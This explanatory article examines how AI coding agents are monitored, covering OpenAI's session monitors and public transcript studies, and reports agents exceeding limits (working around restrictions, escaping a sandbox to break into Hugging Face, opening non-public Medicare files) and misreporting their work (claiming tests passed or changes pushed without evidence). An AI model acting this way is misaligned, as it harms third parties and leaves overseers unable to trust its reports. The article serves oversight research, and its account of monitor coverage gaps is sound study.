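OpenAI described its system in March 2026, after running it for five months. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), it covers the coding agents that the company's own staff use. Some of these agents can reach internal systems and read the code of the safeguards that restrict them. The review works like this:

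1. After a session ends, the monitor receives the whole conversation. This includes messages, tool calls, tool outputs and the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it replies or acts.
2. A model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules.
3. The monitor assigns a category and a severity level, within 30 minutes of the session's end.
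4. Safety and security staff investigate the suspicious sessions. The monitor does not pass the others on to people.

This is much more than Elastic's hook log or Coder's gateway keeps.

Over the five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor raised about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read them all, or one for every 20,000 sessions if the total was 20 million.

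OpenAI found that its agents were sometimes too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, the company's own instructions to the agent had encouraged this, which a log of blocked commands would not have revealed. Rewriting the instructions made similar incidents rarer but did not end them.

Less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic goes unmonitored, mainly from custom or local setups. That could still be thousands of sessions, and agents may be most likely to do something unexpected in unusual setups.

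In the example session, the monitor's input would include both exposed secrets. But the agent did what the developer asked, so the monitor might well flag nothing unless the company's rules forbid printing credentials. OpenAI also has less reason to worry about this kind of exposure because it is both the employer and the provider. Another company would need a secret scanner as well.

### Catching every reported case

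IT Brief UK also reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, as well as others they had not. Employees could report only what they noticed, and such cases are probably easier for a model to spot too, so the monitor's recall across all cases may be lower.

Suppose there were 1,000 problem sessions. Employees reported 40 of them, and the monitor flagged all 40, along with 160 of the other 960:

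- share of reported cases caught: 40 / 40 = 100 per cent
- share of all cases caught: 200 / 1,000 = 20 per cent

These numbers are invented. A company in this position would know about the 40 and the 200 but not the 1,000, so it could calculate only the more favorable figure. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic.

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would give a fair estimate of how many problems the monitor missed, but the sample must be large when problems are rare. If the 800 missed sessions were spread over 20 million, a sample of 10,000 would contain none of them about two times in three. Planting known cases is more practical. The latest monitor caught every case in a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI said the test was easier in several ways than monitoring real work.

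The monitor and the agents also come from the same company. If training has led an agent to treat some shortcut as acceptable, a closely related model may not flag it. A second monitor from a different model family could catch some of these shared mistakes.

### From action to discovery

When a monitor waits for a session to end, the delay consists of the rest of the session, the wait for the review, and the time until a person reads the alert. In the example session, the password leaves the machine in request 6, and the agent makes 19 more requests before the review can begin. For a session this short, the team might still hear about a problem within the hour.

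The rest of the session can last much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for review. One Copilot session in the Soei study spanned about 43 days.

Other incidents can also go unnoticed for weeks. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, about eight weeks later, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, about four weeks after that, according to documents tabled in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent was researching medical spending, so a monitor for coding sessions may never have received its transcript.

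OpenAI found the incident when it later reviewed stored runs, which it could do only because the records still existed. A Claude Code transcript with the default retention period would have been due for deletion in mid-July.

### Moving the review into the session

OpenAI has since stopped relying on review after the session. In July 2026, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model that can work on one task for days or weeks. During internal use, it got around some restrictions through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows the whole session as it runs. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

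OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier tasks with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. A replayed agent doesn't always repeat what it did the first time, so this was only a rough test. Because the new monitor intervenes, a false alarm now interrupts someone's work. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

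A larger change followed in October, when OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system with several layers. For most traffic, the first check uses activation probes, small classifiers that detect suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Internal Codex sessions go straight to a reviewing model instead, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026). The reviewing model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent compacts its conversation. If OpenAI uses "turn" as Bolin does, for everything between a request and the final answer, one turn can still be very long. The company plans to check at least every 30 minutes.

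When the reviewing model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the rest of the transcript and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, another layer compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before anyone receives an alert, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains. This comparison could reveal network connections that a script made but the transcript does not record.

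In September, the monitor flagged a training run within 15 minutes of a model reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

OpenAI also replayed an incident from July, in which its agents left an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the environment, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI had expanded the monitor in response to the July incident. Diario TI reports that the original evaluations ran without such a monitor, so better coverage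 would have mattered more than better accuracy.

The written reasoning that the monitor reads may become less useful. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write in it. Improvement in either could give a monitor less evidence. The OpenAI researchers call these measures imperfect, but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Tool calls and outputs would still be available, and other companies are more likely to have these than the reasoning.

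### Sessions that developers publish

OpenAI's sessions are private, so outsiders can't check its count of alerts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a collection of sessions that other researchers can examine. The sessions come from developers who installed Entire, a tool that saves the transcripts of several coding agents on a separate branch of the project's git repository. Entire also links each transcript to the commit, or saved change, that the session contributed to. The researchers search GitHub for public repositories with such a branch and download the transcripts if the project's licence allows redistribution.

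The first release, in April 2026, had 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories. By September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 prompts and about 2 million tool calls.

Before publishing the data, the researchers remove names, email addresses and other personal details with one program and credentials with another, the scanner TruffleHog. They say they remove personal details from prompts and replies but do not mention tool output, where both secrets in the example session first appear. TruffleHog also misses some credentials, as Mishra's test showed, so anyone reusing the collection should scan it again. Redaction changes only the researchers' copy, and the original transcript remains on the developer's public branch.

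Because sessions are linked to commits, researchers can measure how much of the agents' code ended up in a commit. In the September release, the share was 59.4 per cent. Developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, while Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3 per cent of turns.

### What developers objected to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at these objections in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these, 5,785 came from SWE-chat and 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as text files in the project's folder. Some developers publish these files with their code, and the researchers collected all they could find on 30 April 2026. The oldest are from September 2024.

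They used GPT-5.4 to find and classify the problems:

1. The model reads each session as a whole, because a complaint may make sense only alongside an instruction from several messages earlier. Developers' messages are complete, but long agent turns are cut in the middle.
2. It lists the episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, with quotations as evidence.
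3. In a second pass, it checks whether the quotations support each claim. This left 16,118 of 29,896 episodes.
4. It labels each remaining episode by form, cause, damage and how the problem was resolved.

The second pass removed 46 per cent of the model's findings. In some cases, the model had flagged behaviour that the developer had not objected to. In others, it had attributed a failure to the agent when nobody could judge this without files that were missing from the log. A company that has a model review its own sessions should expect similar mistakes, and a second pass is an easy way to remove many of them.

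Two experts then read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 per cent genuine. They also rated how completely the model had found the episodes in 30 sessions, and the average was 1.77 out of 2.

The episodes took seven main forms. One episode can have several, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent:

| What the agent did | All sessions | In code editors | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
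| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misunderstood the request | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the fault | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

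Tang and colleagues found that 90.5 per cent of the episodes led only to wasted effort or lost trust for developers. Another 8.4 per cent caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. These shares are approximate because a model graded the severity of the damage, and its grades matched those of experts in only 64 per cent of a sample of 100 episodes.

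Their other headline figure is that 91.5 per cent of visible resolutions came only after the developer explicitly corrected the agent. But only 9.3 per cent of episodes had a resolution visible in the logs. The method also makes a high figure likely, because the study counts an episode only if the developer objected. It would normally leave out mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed before anyone complained.

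For the same reason, the study provides little information about leaks. Developers don't object to an exposure they haven't noticed, so the example session would probably contribute no episode.

The results could still help a team decide which sessions to read. When a session had at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.6 per cent when it had none. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per developer message fell, but broken instructions and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them.

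### What agents leave out of their reports

A developer who comes back to a finished session may read only the agent's closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of the session this message covers. They used the first release of SWE-chat, with its 355,942 tool calls. A model split each closing message into separate claims, such as a statement that the agent had edited a certain file. Simple rules matched claims to the log by file name or command, and the model judged most of the others. The omission rate for a session is then

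omission = 1 − (logged actions that match a claim) / (all logged actions)

The average over 5,115 sessions was 0.906, so the closing message referred to about one action in eleven. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Much of this comes from how the measure works. The median session had 59 actions and the median closing message had four claims, each of which could match only one action. Even if all four matched different actions, the omission rate would be 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. A statement such as "I read all twelve configuration files" would count as one action reported and eleven omitted. The log also covers the whole session, while only the last message counts as the report. If the developer made five requests and the agent reported on each one, the first four reports would not count.

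The figure therefore doesn't measure how much agents conceal, but it does confirm that a closing message is a poor substitute for a log. In the example session, the agent's summary repeats the database URL but may not mention `settings.py`. A developer who read only the summary might replace the password and leave the exposed API key in use.

A related test has the same limitation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the agent's closing message and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. The average F1 score was 0.202. But a list of four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59 actions (2 × 4 / (4 + 59)).

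They checked two of the steps that depended on a model by hand. Extracting plans from the agent's earlier messages worked well enough, with an F1 score of 0.81, but judging whether the log supported a claim failed. On a sample of 99 claims, the model and the human reader agreed only 56 per cent of the time. The model accepted 67 per cent of the claims, while the human reader accepted 36 per cent.

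Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3 per cent of all claims lacked support. They keep the omission rate because a lenient model matches too many actions, which would make omission look lower than it is. That reasoning is sound for this one error, but counting only the last message and allowing one action per claim both raise the rate. Neither hand check tested the omission rate.

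The individual mismatches are more useful to a reviewer. One closing message said all tests had passed, but the log contained only text searches of the test files. Another said the agent had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push command. A program could look for such cases by checking whether a test command came before the claim, much as Soei looks for a check after the last edit. A script may have run the tests without naming them, so a person should review each mismatch before calling the claim false.

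Estimates of how often agents misreport their work depend heavily on the definition of misreporting. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8 per cent of SWE-chat sessions. Tang and colleagues found about 3,600 episodes of inaccurate reporting in 20,574 sessions, so up to 18 per cent of sessions could be affected.

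Closing messages may also be least reliable when an agent departs from its stated plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared 2,327 of them with the agent's stated plan and the actions it took. The message resembled the actions when the agent followed its plan, but the further the agent departed from the plan, the more the message resembled the plan instead. The comparison is coarse because the researchers sorted everything into six broad types of action, such as reading and writing.

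### Who is missing from the public logs

The developers in these collections chose to record and publish their sessions. People who work on a bank's private code or with patient records are mostly absent. Developers who know that strangers can read their sessions may also be more careful about what they paste into a prompt, so a count of secrets in SWE-chat would probably underestimate how often they appear in private work.

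SWE-chat draws heavily on a few sources. About 16 per cent of its sessions come from Entire's own repository, and Claude Code accounted for 85 per cent of the first release and 68.8 per cent of the September one. The set that Tang and colleagues used is more varied, with about a third of its sessions from Claude Code, but the logs do not identify the agent for 44 per cent of sessions.

SWE-chat also misses sessions in which the developer discarded all of the agent's work, because Entire stores a transcript only with a commit. Baumann and colleagues estimate how much this could change the average success score, which was 73.2 out of 100 for the recorded sessions, as rated by a model. If 10 per cent of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 65.9, and with 30 per cent it would be 51.2. An investigator might find the abandoned sessions the most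 interesting, since a developer may have stopped the agent because it was doing something alarming.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the first release of SWE-chat, and Tang and colleagues probably analysed most of those sessions too, so agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation.

The results can also change quickly as the collection grows. In the April release, 44.3 per cent of agent-written code ended up in a commit, compared with 59.4 per cent in September. Agents may have improved, but the mix of developers and products also changed. A company that wants to know how often its agents go wrong would do better to draw a random sample of its own sessions and have two people label them independently.
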